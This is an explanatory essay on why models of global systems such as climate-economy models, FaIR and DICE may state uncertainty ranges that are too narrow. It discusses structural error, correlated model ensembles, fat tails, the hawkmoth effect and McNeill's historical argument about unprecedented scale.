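# Overconfidence in models of complex global systems: unknown unknowns, unprecedented scale and the limits of prediction

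## What global models are and what it means for one to be overconfident

A global model is a set of equations, usually run on a computer, that represents a planet-wide system, such as the climate, the world economy, energy use, population, or the network of firms that supply one another. Governments use these models to make decisions that can't be tested beforehand. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, count more than 60 major US regulations whose official analysis used a model-based estimate of the harm done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

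Modellers never know all their inputs exactly, so they often publish a range with their result, along with the probability that the true value lies inside it. Overconfidence in global modelling mostly means that these ranges are too narrow, so the true value falls outside them more often than the modellers claimed.

### What goes in and what comes out

A full climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of boxes. It takes in sunlight, greenhouse gases and airborne particles, computes how heat, air and water move between boxes, and outputs temperature, rainfall and much else for each place. These models are slow and costly to run, so much policy work uses simple climate models, which imitate the large ones with a handful of equations. One of these, FaIR (Finite Amplitude Impulse Response), takes in yearly emissions, computes how much of each gas stays in the air and how much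 heat the gases trap, and outputs the average warming of the Earth's surface. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports that FaIR's developers varied 44 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and notes that models of this type typically yield only planet-wide or similarly aggregated quantities.

A macroeconomic model takes in workers, capital (machines and buildings) and the state of technology, and gives out production and income. The growth model inside DICE-2023, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, computes world output before any climate costs as

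Q = A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity and γ sets how strongly output responds to capital. People save part of the output, the savings become new capital, and the calculation repeats for the next period. Central banks use more detailed models, with prices and interest rates, and look a few years ahead where DICE looks a century or more.

DICE is a combined climate-economy model, also called an integrated assessment model. Its inputs include population and productivity. The growth equations use these to calculate output and emissions, a version of the FaIR climate model calculates the resulting warming, and a damage equation then reduces output by 3.1% at 3°C of warming and 7.0% at 4.5°C. The model produces paths for income, emissions and temperature, as well as the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon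 dioxide.

A supply-network model starts from a map of who buys what from whom and how much stock each firm keeps. The modeller simulates a flood or strike that stops one supplier, and the program computes day by day which customers run short, which of their customers then run short, and how much production the world loses. A related kind of model traces effects through trade and prices. The farming part of Rennert and colleagues' work is based on one, which follows a change in crop yields through markets in 16 regions and calculates each region's gain or loss.

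Most long-range results from these models are projections. A projection gives the outcome that follows if certain assumptions hold, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming over this century of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carry out their pledges. If governments tighten their policies and the world warms by 2.4°C, that would not make the 2.8°C projection wrong, because it assumed that current policies would continue. A fair test of a projection has to separate errors in the model from errors in the input assumptions.

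### One range from start to finish

Rennert and colleagues estimate the social cost of carbon dioxide at $185 a tonne, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413. They used a combined model called GIVE (Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator). They first drew one possible future at random, made up of paths for population, income and emissions, and a set of parameters for the climate and the damage it does. They ran the model to the year 2300 on that future, then ran it again with a small amount of extra carbon dioxide emitted in 2020. The difference in damages, per tonne and converted to present value, is one estimate of the social cost. They repeated this 10,000 times with new random draws. The range of $44 to $413 leaves out the 500 lowest and 500 highest estimates.

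What the range covers depends on what the team let vary.

| Part of the calculation | Varied from run to run | Fixed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| People and income | Paths for 184 countries | The method that generated the paths |
| Emissions | Carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide | One scenario for all other gases and particles |
| Climate | 2,237 sets of FaIR parameters | FaIR's equations |
| Sea level | Ice, ocean and glacier parameters | The equations, and a rule that coasts adapt at least cost |
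| Damages | Parameters for deaths and for farming | The list of four kinds of damage; the energy cost of each degree |
| Present value | The growth rate that enters the discount rate | The two parameters that express impatience and aversion to risk |

The developers began with a million parameter sets and kept the 2,237 that reproduced, among other things, the observed warming since 1850 and the heat the ocean has absorbed since 1971 (*FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set*, 2021).

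The settings in the last row of the table have a large effect on the estimate. Economists use a discount rate to convert future harm into present value. GIVE sets this rate as r = ρ + ηg, where ρ is the rate of pure impatience, g is the growth rate and η is a parameter that multiplies growth. The main result uses ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.24, so a run with 1% growth has a discount rate of 1.44% a year and a run with 2% growth has a rate of 2.68%. Only growth varies between runs. When Rennert and colleagues chose values of ρ and η that gave a near-term rate of 3%, the average fell to $80 and the range to $12–$197. With a near-term rate of 1.5%, the average was $308 and the range $94–$626. The headline range of $44–$413 doesn't include the effect of choosing between these settings, which the team reports separately. It also leaves out further kinds of damage, which the team says would probably raise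 the figure.

Small differences in procedure can greatly change a range. *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024) compares two 90% intervals from the FaIR climate model for warming in 2050 under a high-emissions scenario. Drawing parameters directly from their initial assumed distributions gave 1.55–3.97°C. Fitting the parameters to data first gave 2.11–2.48°C, less than a sixth of the width. Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, obtained two very different projections for the same future scenario after replacing one emissions dataset with a newer one, even though they held both versions to similar climate constraints. A narrower range is more useful if it reflects the real uncertainty, but its width alone doesn't show whether it does.

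### Too narrow, or off to one side

The test for overconfidence is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 ranges, each with 90% confidence. About 90 of them should contain the true value. If only 60 do, the forecaster is overprecise. A single miss proves very little, because a well-calibrated forecaster should miss about one time in ten.

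The word "overprecision" comes from psychology. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers used "overconfidence" to mean three things: overrating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The third is overprecision, and it was the most persistent of the three. In the studies they review, people answered quiz questions, such as how long the Nile is, by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the right answer. The ranges contained it less than half the time. Whether professional forecasters who use models do better has to be judged from their own record.

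Bias, the tendency to guess too high or too low, is a different fault from overconfidence. If the true value was above the range in 20 of the forecaster's 40 misses and below it in the other 20, the ranges were centered about right but too narrow. If it was above the range in 38 of them, the forecaster was guessing low, and the main remedy is to move the ranges up. The two faults often occur together, and counting misses alone is not enough to distinguish them.

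Testing calibration also requires an observed outcome. Nobody will ever observe the true social cost of carbon, so nobody can check whether it falls within $44–$413. Evidence about calibration has to come from quantities that people later measure, such as economic growth, population or energy use.

### Spread, and what lies far out

To judge whether a range is too narrow, statisticians need a measure of spread. They usually use the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of outcomes from their average. It is most informative when outcomes follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that tends to appear when many small independent influences add up. About 68% of outcomes then lie within one standard deviation of the average, 90% within 1.64 and 95% within two.

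Barrage and Nordhaus assume a normal distribution for the long-run growth of consumption per person, with a standard deviation of one percentage point a year. If the central estimate were 2% a year, the 95% range would run from about 0% to 4%. This standard deviation looks modest, but it produces a very wide range of outcomes over 80 years. Consumption per person would stay the same at 0% growth and rise to about 23 times its starting level at 4%.

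By the same arithmetic, if errors are normal and centred in the right place, ranges that claim 90% but catch only those 60 outcomes out of 100 are about half as wide as they should be. Luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall if the errors are independent, because a calibrated forecaster's number of hits would then have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, and 60 is ten standard deviations below the expected 90. However, independence is a large assumption in global forecasting. One worldwide recession can make a hundred national forecasts miss together, and those hundred misses are little more evidence of overconfidence than a single miss.

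A wrong standard deviation distorts the estimated chance of an outcome much more when the outcome is far from the average. Under the normal curve, an outcome more than five standard deviations above the average has a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, the same outcome is only two and a half standard deviations above the average, and its chance is about one in 160.

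The curve itself may also be wrong. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a normal curve. Adult height is close to normal, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. City sizes have a fat tail, and a few cities are thousands of times larger than the typical town. A common formula for such cases is the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α). With α = 2, each doubling of the size cuts the chance to a quarter, however large the size already is. Under the normal curve, moving from three standard deviations above the average to six cuts the chance by a factor of about 1.4 million. A normal curve and a power law can give similar probabilities for ordinary years but very different ones for the worst year in a century.

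### What a range can leave out

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind of uncertainty to express as a range. For example, nobody knows exactly how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but that number is a parameter in the equations, so the modeller can try many values.

Structural error lies in a model's equations. DICE's damage equation is a smooth curve that rises with the square of the temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus say that it is not well suited to warming above 4°C and does not reflect concerns about thresholds, beyond which a small further change has a large or lasting effect. No choice of parameters can give this curve an abrupt jump. Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, list structural uncertainty separately from parametric uncertainty and warn that readers may mistake a range that holds only under strong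 assumptions for one that holds unconditionally. One partial remedy is an ensemble, a set of runs or of different models whose spread serves as a guide to the uncertainty.

An unknown unknown is a possibility that forecasters haven't thought of, so they assign it no probability. When refrigerators began using chlorofluorocarbons around 1930, chemists valued the chemicals for being nonflammable and nontoxic. Until the 1970s, nobody had considered that they might thin the ozone layer.

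The best-known distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Risk is measurable because the spread of outcomes in a group of similar cases is known, from calculation or from past statistics, as when an insurer covers many thousands of houses against fire. Uncertainty is unmeasurable, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that no such group exists. Knight observed that people use odds under uncertainty anyway, and he did not rule it out. He also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. Dent and colleagues object to the modern habit of citing Knight as proof that probability has no place where uncertainty is unmeasurable, and argue that the alternatives are no less subjective.

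Deep uncertainty is a later and broader term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the forces at work, the probabilities to assign to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. The world's emissions in 2100 are an example. Unlike with the ozone layer in 1930, people can describe the possibilities, but they disagree about how likely each one is. When Rennert and colleagues asked experts for probabilities, the resulting 5–95% range ran from −7 to 62 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. People also disagree about how to value outcomes, as in the choice of a discount rate. In DICE, a constant rate of 5% gives a social cost of carbon of $32 a tonne, and a constant rate of 1% gives $485.

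People disagree about how much of the uncertainty global models capture in their stated ranges. Critics say the ranges are too narrow because they leave out errors in the structure of the models themselves. Some historians and forecasters go further, and expect a civilisation larger, faster and more connected than any before it to keep producing events that could not be anticipated from the past. Defenders reply that the models have a better record than critics claim, and that large connected systems absorb shocks as well as spread them.

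## The case that models leave out their own errors

Choosing better parameters can't repair a structural error, such as a missing process or an equation of the wrong shape. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to points that lie along a curve. The modeller can find the best slope and calculate its margin of error, but no slope will make the line match the curve. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, describe parameters as uncertain when the equations are right and indeterminate when the equations are wrong.

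A range produced by running the same equations with many sets of parameters leaves out the error in the equations themselves. Suppose the uncertain parameters give the result an error with a standard deviation of s, and the faulty equations add an independent error of the same size. The total error then has a standard deviation of √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. A 90% range that allows only for the parameters extends 1.64s to each side, so it contains the truth only about 75% of the time.

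Now suppose that new data halve the error from the parameters, but the equations stay the same. The estimate improves because its total error falls to 1.12s. However, the stated range shrinks to half its former width and now contains the truth only 54% of the time.

Fitting a model to past data can also hide a structural error. If one of FaIR's equations is wrong, choosing parameter sets by how well they reproduce past warming favours values that happen to compensate for the error over the period with data. Those values may not compensate for it in a much warmer world.

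### What researchers report

Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues (2022), in *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines*, audited how often scientists quantified the various errors in their models. They took the original research papers published at the end of 2019 in two representative journals from each of seven fields: climate science, oceanography, ecology, evolution, health science, neuroscience and political science. They assessed 545 papers and kept about 480 for the analysis.

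The team chose one model from each paper and looked for a figure on four sources of uncertainty: the outcome the model explains, the data used to explain it, the parameters, and the structure of the equations. They counted a comparison of two forms of the same equation as reporting structural uncertainty. They dropped cases where a source had no uncertainty to report. In an experiment, for instance, researchers usually know for certain who received the treatment.

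No field dealt with all four sources of uncertainty consistently. Researchers reported parameter uncertainty most often, in nearly every paper in health and political science but only 60% of those in ecology. The best field for structural uncertainty reported it in at least half of its papers. Researchers reported uncertainty in input data least often. Even in oceanography and climate science, which did best, fewer than a quarter of the papers quantified errors in the explanatory data. Simmonds and colleagues also noticed that papers that reported uncertainty rarely carried it into their conclusions, which mostly rested on central estimates.

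In one of their examples, a group of researchers reported in 2019 that Germany's insect populations had fallen steeply, and the finding spread as an "insect Armageddon". A second group reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty that the first model's structure had left out, and only one of the five reported declines remained clear.

The audit shows that researchers commonly leave out sources of error, but not how much wider their ranges should be. Simmonds and colleagues recorded whether a paper gave a figure, and did not judge whether the figure was right or how far an omission had changed the result. Some gaps are reasonable, since nobody has the computing power to vary every parameter in a full climate model. The choice of fields depended partly on whom the team knew, and it did not include economics.

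Water modelling is a second case, closer to the planet-wide systems at issue here. Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, collected 2,942 papers that use water models. Only 978 mentioned uncertainty or sensitivity in the title, abstract or keywords. The team read those 978 in full and found that the main text of 30% included a technical sensitivity analysis, which tests how much each input affects the result. They conclude that about 90% of all the papers may have produced numbers without a stringent analysis of this kind. That figure assumes that none of the other 1,964 papers included one, so it is probably somewhat too high.

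Three-quarters of the analyses that did exist varied 13 inputs or fewer, and the median was seven. By comparison, WaterGAP, one of the global water models, has 30 parameters.

Puy and colleagues also compared the language of about 755,000 abstracts from 14 fields. Epidemic, water and climate-economy modellers used more assertive words than cautious ones, in proportions close to those in physics, and water modellers backed their findings with more numbers than researchers in thermodynamics did. This comparison is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the count of missing analyses, because the team's list of assertive words includes "predict" and "accurate", which modellers need to describe their work no matter how sure they are of it.

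### What agreement among models is worth

Modellers who worry about a model's structure often compare several models. If thirty models with different equations give similar answers, the answer looks more reliable, but how much more reliable it is depends on whether the models' errors are independent.

Climate models are not independent of one another. Modelling centres borrow code from each other, and several European centres use the same ocean model, NEMO. No centre has the computing power to represent individual clouds across the whole planet for a century, so they all use approximate formulas instead. They then adjust their models against many of the same observations. Two of the climate-economy models in the previous section, GIVE and DICE-2023, also both calculate warming with a version of FaIR. If they agree on how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, their agreement is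 little more evidence than one model's answer.

A short calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose each of n models has an error with standard deviation s, and any two of the errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. To find the variance of the average error, add up the n variances of s² and the n(n − 1) shared terms of rs², and divide by n²:

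variance of the average = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of s. If the errors of 30 models are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.18s. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72s, about four times as much. Adding more models would hardly help, because at that correlation the standard deviation can't fall below about 0.71s. Averaging 30 such models reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones.

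Comparing the models doesn't reveal the shared error, because that error shifts all their results by the same amount. The models differ only in the part of the error they don't share, which has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r). As the correlation rises, the models agree more closely and their average gets less accurate. The table shows this for 30 models. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the models' results around their own average.

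| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the average | Spread among the models | Chance that the average ± two spreads contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18s | 1.00s | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.72s | 0.71s | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.90s | 0.45s | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.95s | 0.32s | 49% |

The worst mistake is to treat the models as independent and divide their spread by √30, as a pollster would with 30 separate samples. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a 95% range calculated this way contains the true value only about 28% of the time. Using the full spread as the range is much safer. It happens to be about right at a correlation of 0.5, but is also too narrow at higher correlations.

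Climate scientists know this, and some of them correct for it. For its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range that held the middle 90% of the models' projections of global temperature and gave it a probability of only 66% or more, to allow for errors the models might share. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.75 would justify this reduction. However, the panel chose the reduction by expert judgment. Nobody can calculate the correlation from the models alone, because that requires comparing their predictions with later observations, which don't yet exist for the climate of 2100.

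Disagreement between models can therefore be useful. Dent and colleagues argue that two models with different approaches can improve a decision if their assumptions and data are open to inspection, and that the danger is treating inconsistent models as equivalent. They also warn about chains of models, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. If an economist takes a single warming figure from a climate model, the climate model's uncertainty and assumptions are lost, and the economist's final range can't include them.

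### Whether more detail helps

Puy and Saltelli (2022) argue in *Mind the hubris* that extending a model to include what its equations leave out can make it more uncertain. In their example, modellers may extend a model of how an aquifer becomes polluted to follow the pollution to the surface, then into crops, and finally into the health of the people who eat them. Each stage needs new parameters, which modellers must estimate with some error, and there are often several defensible ways to write the equation, so errors accumulate from one stage to the next.

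Parameters also interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. If the harm from a pollutant equals the amount people eat multiplied by its toxicity, an error in the amount matters more when the toxicity is high. With k parameters, there are 2^k − k − 1 possible interactions among two or more of them, which is 4 for three parameters, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. Most may have no noticeable effect in a given model, but the modeller can't know which ones matter without testing them.

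Models become harder to test as they gain parameters. Trying ten values of each parameter in every combination takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and ten billion for ten. Many modellers instead vary one parameter at a time, holding the others at their standard values. This misses what happens when several parameters take extreme values together, as they do in nearly all the combinations in a large model. Puy and Saltelli compare this to drawing a circle inside a square, which leaves out the corners, or 21% of the area. A sphere inside a cube leaves out almost half the volume, and the equivalent shape for ten parameters leaves out 99.7%. Puy and colleagues apply the same measure to WaterGAP's 30 parameters, where changing one at a time explores about two parts in a hundred trillion of the possibilities.

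These numbers are less discouraging for somebody who only wants a range. Each of GIVE's 10,000 runs drew all the parameters at random together, and the accuracy of a range estimated this way depends on the number of runs, not the number of parameters. Ten thousand draws estimate the 5% and 95% points about as well for a hundred parameters as for three. However, the method needs a model that runs quickly, such as FaIR. Full climate models are too slow, so modellers can explore uncertainty least in the most detailed models. Puy and Saltelli's argument is strongest for these models. If a modeller adds a process, guesses a single value for each new parameter and never varies those values, the model looks more realistic but its range stays as narrow as before.

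The simpler model was no more certain, though, because leaving out crops amounts to assuming that they have no effect. The error from that assumption is structural, so nobody's range includes it. When modellers add crops and explore the process properly, they reveal an error that was already there, so a wider range is an improvement.

Added detail can also remove known errors. The ocean is full of eddies, swirling currents often only tens of kilometres across, which carry heat but which a coarse grid can't represent. Simmonds and colleagues describe how, when modellers refine the grid enough to include eddies, the new result may be close to the truth but outside the range that a careful uncertainty analysis had given for the coarse model. Both defenders of detailed models and critics of stated ranges can cite this case, since the finer grid gave a better answer and that answer was outside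 a range that covered everything the coarse model could do.

Large programs contain plain mistakes as well. Puy and Saltelli report that global climate models average about 500,000 lines of code, and that commercial software may have between 1 and 25 errors in every 1,000 lines. At that rate, a typical climate model would contain between 500 and 12,500 errors. They take seriously an estimate that even on optimistic assumptions, a model of just 20,000 lines is almost certain to give wrong results. But the results may be wrong by too little for anyone to notice, and modellers have a good chance of finding serious mistakes when they compare their output with observed temperatures, winds and rainfall. Small mistakes that affect only conditions outside the historical record are harder to catch.

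### Errors about errors

A stated range is an estimate, so it too can be wrong. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader best known for *The Black Swan*, a book on rare and consequential events, develops this point in *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (2012). He argues that anyone who gives a standard deviation should also give an error for it, then an error for that error, and so on, and that each step raises the chance of extreme outcomes.

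If a forecaster assumes a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average is 0.135%. Now suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.5σ or 0.5σ. At 1.5σ, the outcome is only two standard deviations above the average, and its probability is 2.28%. At 0.5σ, it is six standard deviations above the average, and its probability is about one in a billion. The average of the two probabilities is 1.14%, more than eight times the original figure. The two equally likely errors don't cancel because the original probability was already so close to zero that it could barely fall.

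The effect depends heavily on how far an outcome is from the average. The probability of an outcome more than one standard deviation above the average falls from 15.9% to 13.8%, but beyond five standard deviations it rises from one in 3.5 million to about one in 4,700. Part of the increase comes from the variance, which is now 25% higher. A single normal curve with that variance would put the chance of the three-standard-deviation outcome at 0.36%. The rest of the rise to 1.14% comes from the new curve having a fatter tail than that normal curve.

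Allowing for error in the standard deviation also changes the risk implied by the growth assumption in DICE. With a central estimate of 2% a year and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance that consumption per person shrinks by more than 1% a year over the long run is about one in 740. If the standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points, the chance rises to about one in 88, which a government might plan for even if it would ignore a chance of one in 740.

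Taleb then lets the number of layers of error grow without limit. If the proportional error a is the same at every layer, n layers multiply the variance by (1 + a²)^n, so in the limit the variance is infinite and the normal distribution becomes one with a power-law tail. If the errors shrink quickly enough from one layer to the next, the variance stays finite, but the tail is still somewhat fatter than normal. Taleb argues that a forecaster who knows nothing about the higher layers has to assume the power law.

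The argument is convincing for the first layer of error, but much less so for an endless regress. With an error of 10% at every layer, the variance takes 70 layers to double, and it is hard to say what anyone would still be uncertain about at the seventieth. Taleb writes that an error rate of 0.01% would be enough to make the variance explode. That is true in the limit, but at that rate the variance takes about 69 million layers to double.

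Whether the variance explodes also depends on how the layers of error combine. Taleb introduces the second layer as an error in the first error rate, which makes the standard deviation σ(1 ± a(1 ± a)). His general formula instead multiplies the whole standard deviation by a new factor of (1 ± a) at every layer. If each layer corrects only the one before it, the variance is σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), which never exceeds σ²/(1 − a²). For a = 0.5, this limit is a third above the original variance. So a forecaster can accept that every error estimate has its own error and still get a finite variance. Taleb accepts stopping the regress, as long as the forecaster declares the stopping point as an assumption.

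The size of the first layer is an important open question. The statistician Philip Stark, in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), doubts that modellers can answer it by thinking harder. He points out that a model can produce a probability only if someone has built an assumption about randomness into it. He argues that when nobody has tested that assumption, the resulting uncertainty estimates are typically misleading, though he exempts models that have passed empirical tests. Wendy Parker and James Risbey make a similar complaint about false precision.

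Taleb's errors of 50% or 10% are illustrations, no better tested than the standard deviation they correct. A better figure would come from comparing old ranges with what later happened, as Alexander Shlyakhter did for energy forecasts and physical measurements. *Escape from model land* reports that the errors are large, with very improbable events and "Big Surprises" that the models can't represent happening much too often in applied meteorology, geology and economics.

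### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues argue that for some models a very small structural error can ruin the probabilities altogether, so making the ranges wider, as the arguments so far suggest, may not be enough.

Their argument starts from chaos, the tendency of small differences in a system's starting state to grow rapidly. People often call it the butterfly effect. Weather forecasters cope with it by running a model from many slightly different starting states and turning the spread of results into probabilities. If the equations are exactly right, this works. Frigg and colleagues ask what happens if they are slightly wrong, and their example is an imaginary pond. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. The forecaster believes that each week's value gives the next by the logistic map, a standard example of a chaotic equation:

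next x = 4x(1 − x)

The true rule differs from it a little:

next x = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)(x − 2x³ + x⁴)

The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph because over one week they never differ by more than 0.005, or half a percent of the pond's capacity. But the logistic map roughly doubles a small error every week, and seven doublings turn 0.005 into 0.64. If both equations start at exactly x = 0.3, the forecaster's gives 0.538 after two weeks and the true one gives 0.540. After eight weeks they give 0.448 and 0.345. After ten, the forecaster expects a nearly empty pond, at 0.043, while the true value is 0.347.

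To run the test with probabilities, Frigg and colleagues took 1,024 starting values close to the true one, moved all of them forward under both equations, and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. After two and four weeks the two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well. After eight weeks they barely overlapped, and the forecaster gave high probabilities to values that didn't occur and very low ones to values that did. When the team repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points, the eight-week probabilities agreed in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as far apart as in the first example.

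Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were dangerous to bet on. In a second simulation, the forecaster opened a casino and offered odds on the state of the pond four weeks ahead. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each. They knew no more than the casino, and each followed a fixed rule, such as always staking a tenth of their money on outcomes the casino gave a probability between 1/16 and 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had at least ten times what they started with. When the team gave the casino £1 million and again tried 2,048 starting points, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. Small errors in the odds add up when a casino or an insurer repeatedly takes bets at those odds.

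A small structural error can destroy the value of a model's predictions. Frigg and colleagues call this the "hawkmoth effect", a name the climate researcher Erica Thompson introduced, and consider it worse than the butterfly effect. A forecaster who has the right equations but only a rough idea of the starting state ends up with vague probabilities, while one with the wrong equations may end up with precise but misleading ones.

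The pond forecaster did make an avoidable mistake. The 1,024 starting values allowed for a small error in the fish count but none in the equation. Someone who knew that the equation could be off by 0.005 could add a random amount of about that size every week, and the forecast would then become vague by the eighth week, as it should. But as Frigg and colleagues point out, nobody outside the thought experiment knows the true equation, or when a forecast has gone wrong. A forecaster can still learn something about the size of the error by comparing old forecasts with what happened. Weather forecasters can do this every day, but someone projecting the climate of 2100 can't.

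Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, question the inference from the pond to climate science. They treat it as an argument by analogy, distinguish two readings of how widely it is meant to apply, and hold that differences between the pond and many climate projections weaken it. The pond forecast concerns the state of the system in a particular week, whereas a climate projection concerns averages over decades and how they shift as greenhouse gases accumulate.

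In the pond experiment, the two sets of probabilities look alike again at weeks 16 and 32, because both have settled into a long-run pattern that no longer depends on the starting state. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge this but say it can't be relied on elsewhere, since similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), challenge the mathematics behind Frigg and colleagues' argument. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves its pattern of behaviour essentially the same. Frigg and colleagues rely on a theorem that Stephen Smale proved in 1966, which implies that some systems have no structurally stable system close to them. They infer that a modeller is not justified in assuming stability.

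Nabergall and colleagues answer that a lack of structural stability is much weaker than chaos. In a typical chaotic system, almost every nearby starting state leads somewhere different. A system can lack structural stability because a single nearby equation behaves differently, even if nearly all the others give much the same forecasts. To show that small structural errors generally ruin forecasts, one would have to show that most small changes to the equations do so, and Smale's theorem doesn't show this.

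They also deny that the two pond equations are close, and the speed of the pond's dynamics supports this view. Where errors double every week, an error of 0.005 a week is large, and it outgrows one of the 32 intervals in about three weeks. If the equation were a thousand times more accurate, the forecast would last about ten weeks longer. Frigg and colleagues are therefore right that any error in a chaotic equation eventually spoils a forecast of the exact state. But this may happen soon or very late, depending on the size of the error and how fast it grows, which differ from model to model.

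Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error can spoil a forecast, and discuss Hurricane Sandy, which struck the United States in 2012, as a real example. They add that weather forecasts have improved as modellers represented physical processes in more detail, which suggests that a model can be useful without being perfect.

Neither side has a proof that settles the matter. Frigg and colleagues say they know of no rigorous proof that probabilities drift apart whenever a system is structurally unstable, and they call their generalisation a plausibility argument. They want to shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model has to show that it is stable. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms and state their claim conditionally. They argue that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural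 error places limits in principle on its probability forecasts. The 2014 claim covered any nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error. The conditional version is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether climate models are unstable in a way that affects the quantities people want from them.

The answer may differ from one quantity to another. *Climate modelling and structural stability* connects the dispute with Frigg and co-authors' earlier criticism of UKCP09, a set of British projections from 2009 that gave probabilities for local temperature and rainfall decades ahead. Local rainfall depends on winds and storm tracks, which models represent less well than the planet's overall heat balance, and forecasters have no long series of old local projections to check. Global average temperature is a better case for the modellers, whose projections of it since the 1970s have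 been fairly accurate, even though the equations were much cruder than today's and certainly contained structural errors.

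## The case from history that unprecedented scale brings more surprises

Comparing old forecasts with what happened helps a modeller judge future errors only if the future resembles the past. Several historians doubt that it still does. They argue that human activity is now so large, fast and closely connected that it has no precedent, and that surprises are therefore inevitable. J. R. McNeill expects shocks to keep coming, while Stephen Davies and McNeill's father, William, expect fewer but much larger disasters.

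### An experiment without a control

J. R. McNeill's *Something New Under the Sun* (2000) is a history of how people changed air, water, soil and living things in the twentieth century. Most of the activities involved, such as burning fuel, clearing forests and damming rivers, were thousands of years old. McNeill argued that the amounts were new, and that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Smoke from a medieval town dirtied that town's air, but twentieth-century emissions altered the chemistry of the whole atmosphere. He called this an uncontrolled experiment on the earth. It has no control because there is no second, unaltered planet to compare with this one.

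Past trends are no guide once a system crosses a threshold. Fleets fished for cod off Newfoundland for centuries before factory trawlers sharply increased the catch in the 1960s. By 1992, so few cod remained that Canada closed the fishery.

McNeill concluded in *Something New Under the Sun* (2000), as quoted in American Scientist's review, that people have built a fossil-fuel civilisation so disruptive to nature that it "guarantees surprises and shocks". He added that such upheaval favours adaptable and clever creatures, and that these traits allowed people to build this civilisation. He called the result an "interesting gamble".

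Food illustrates McNeill's point. According to Pollock's notes on *Something New Under the Sun*, McNeill estimated that without the farming methods that spread after 1940, the world of 1996 would have needed extra prime farmland the size of North America. Those methods make farmers depend on distant suppliers of seed, fertiliser and credit, so the food supply depends on political stability, which in turn depends on the food supply. McNeill saw a drift towards greater complexity and "potential vulnerability to disruption", but he did not claim that shocks were certain.

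McNeill explained why surprises should come but did not count them, so readers can't check whether the twentieth century had more of them than the nineteenth. *American Scientist*'s reviewer also faulted him for neglecting countertrends, such as falling birth rates, cleaner energy, the shift from industry to services and mandatory cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Michael Bess (2002), in another review of *Something New Under the Sun*, thought McNeill underrated the environmental reforms of 1960 to 2000, which the book covers in eight pages.

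This criticism is only partly fair. McNeill did report that the energy the world used per unit of economic output peaked around 1925 and had fallen by nearly half by 1990. But industrial output grew 40-fold over the century, so even if every industry had halved the energy and materials it used per unit, the total would have grown 20-fold. Still, his argument depends on human pressure on the planet continuing to go beyond past experience, and it is weaker wherever that pressure levels off or falls, as it did with chlorofluorocarbons.

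### Fewer disasters, but larger ones

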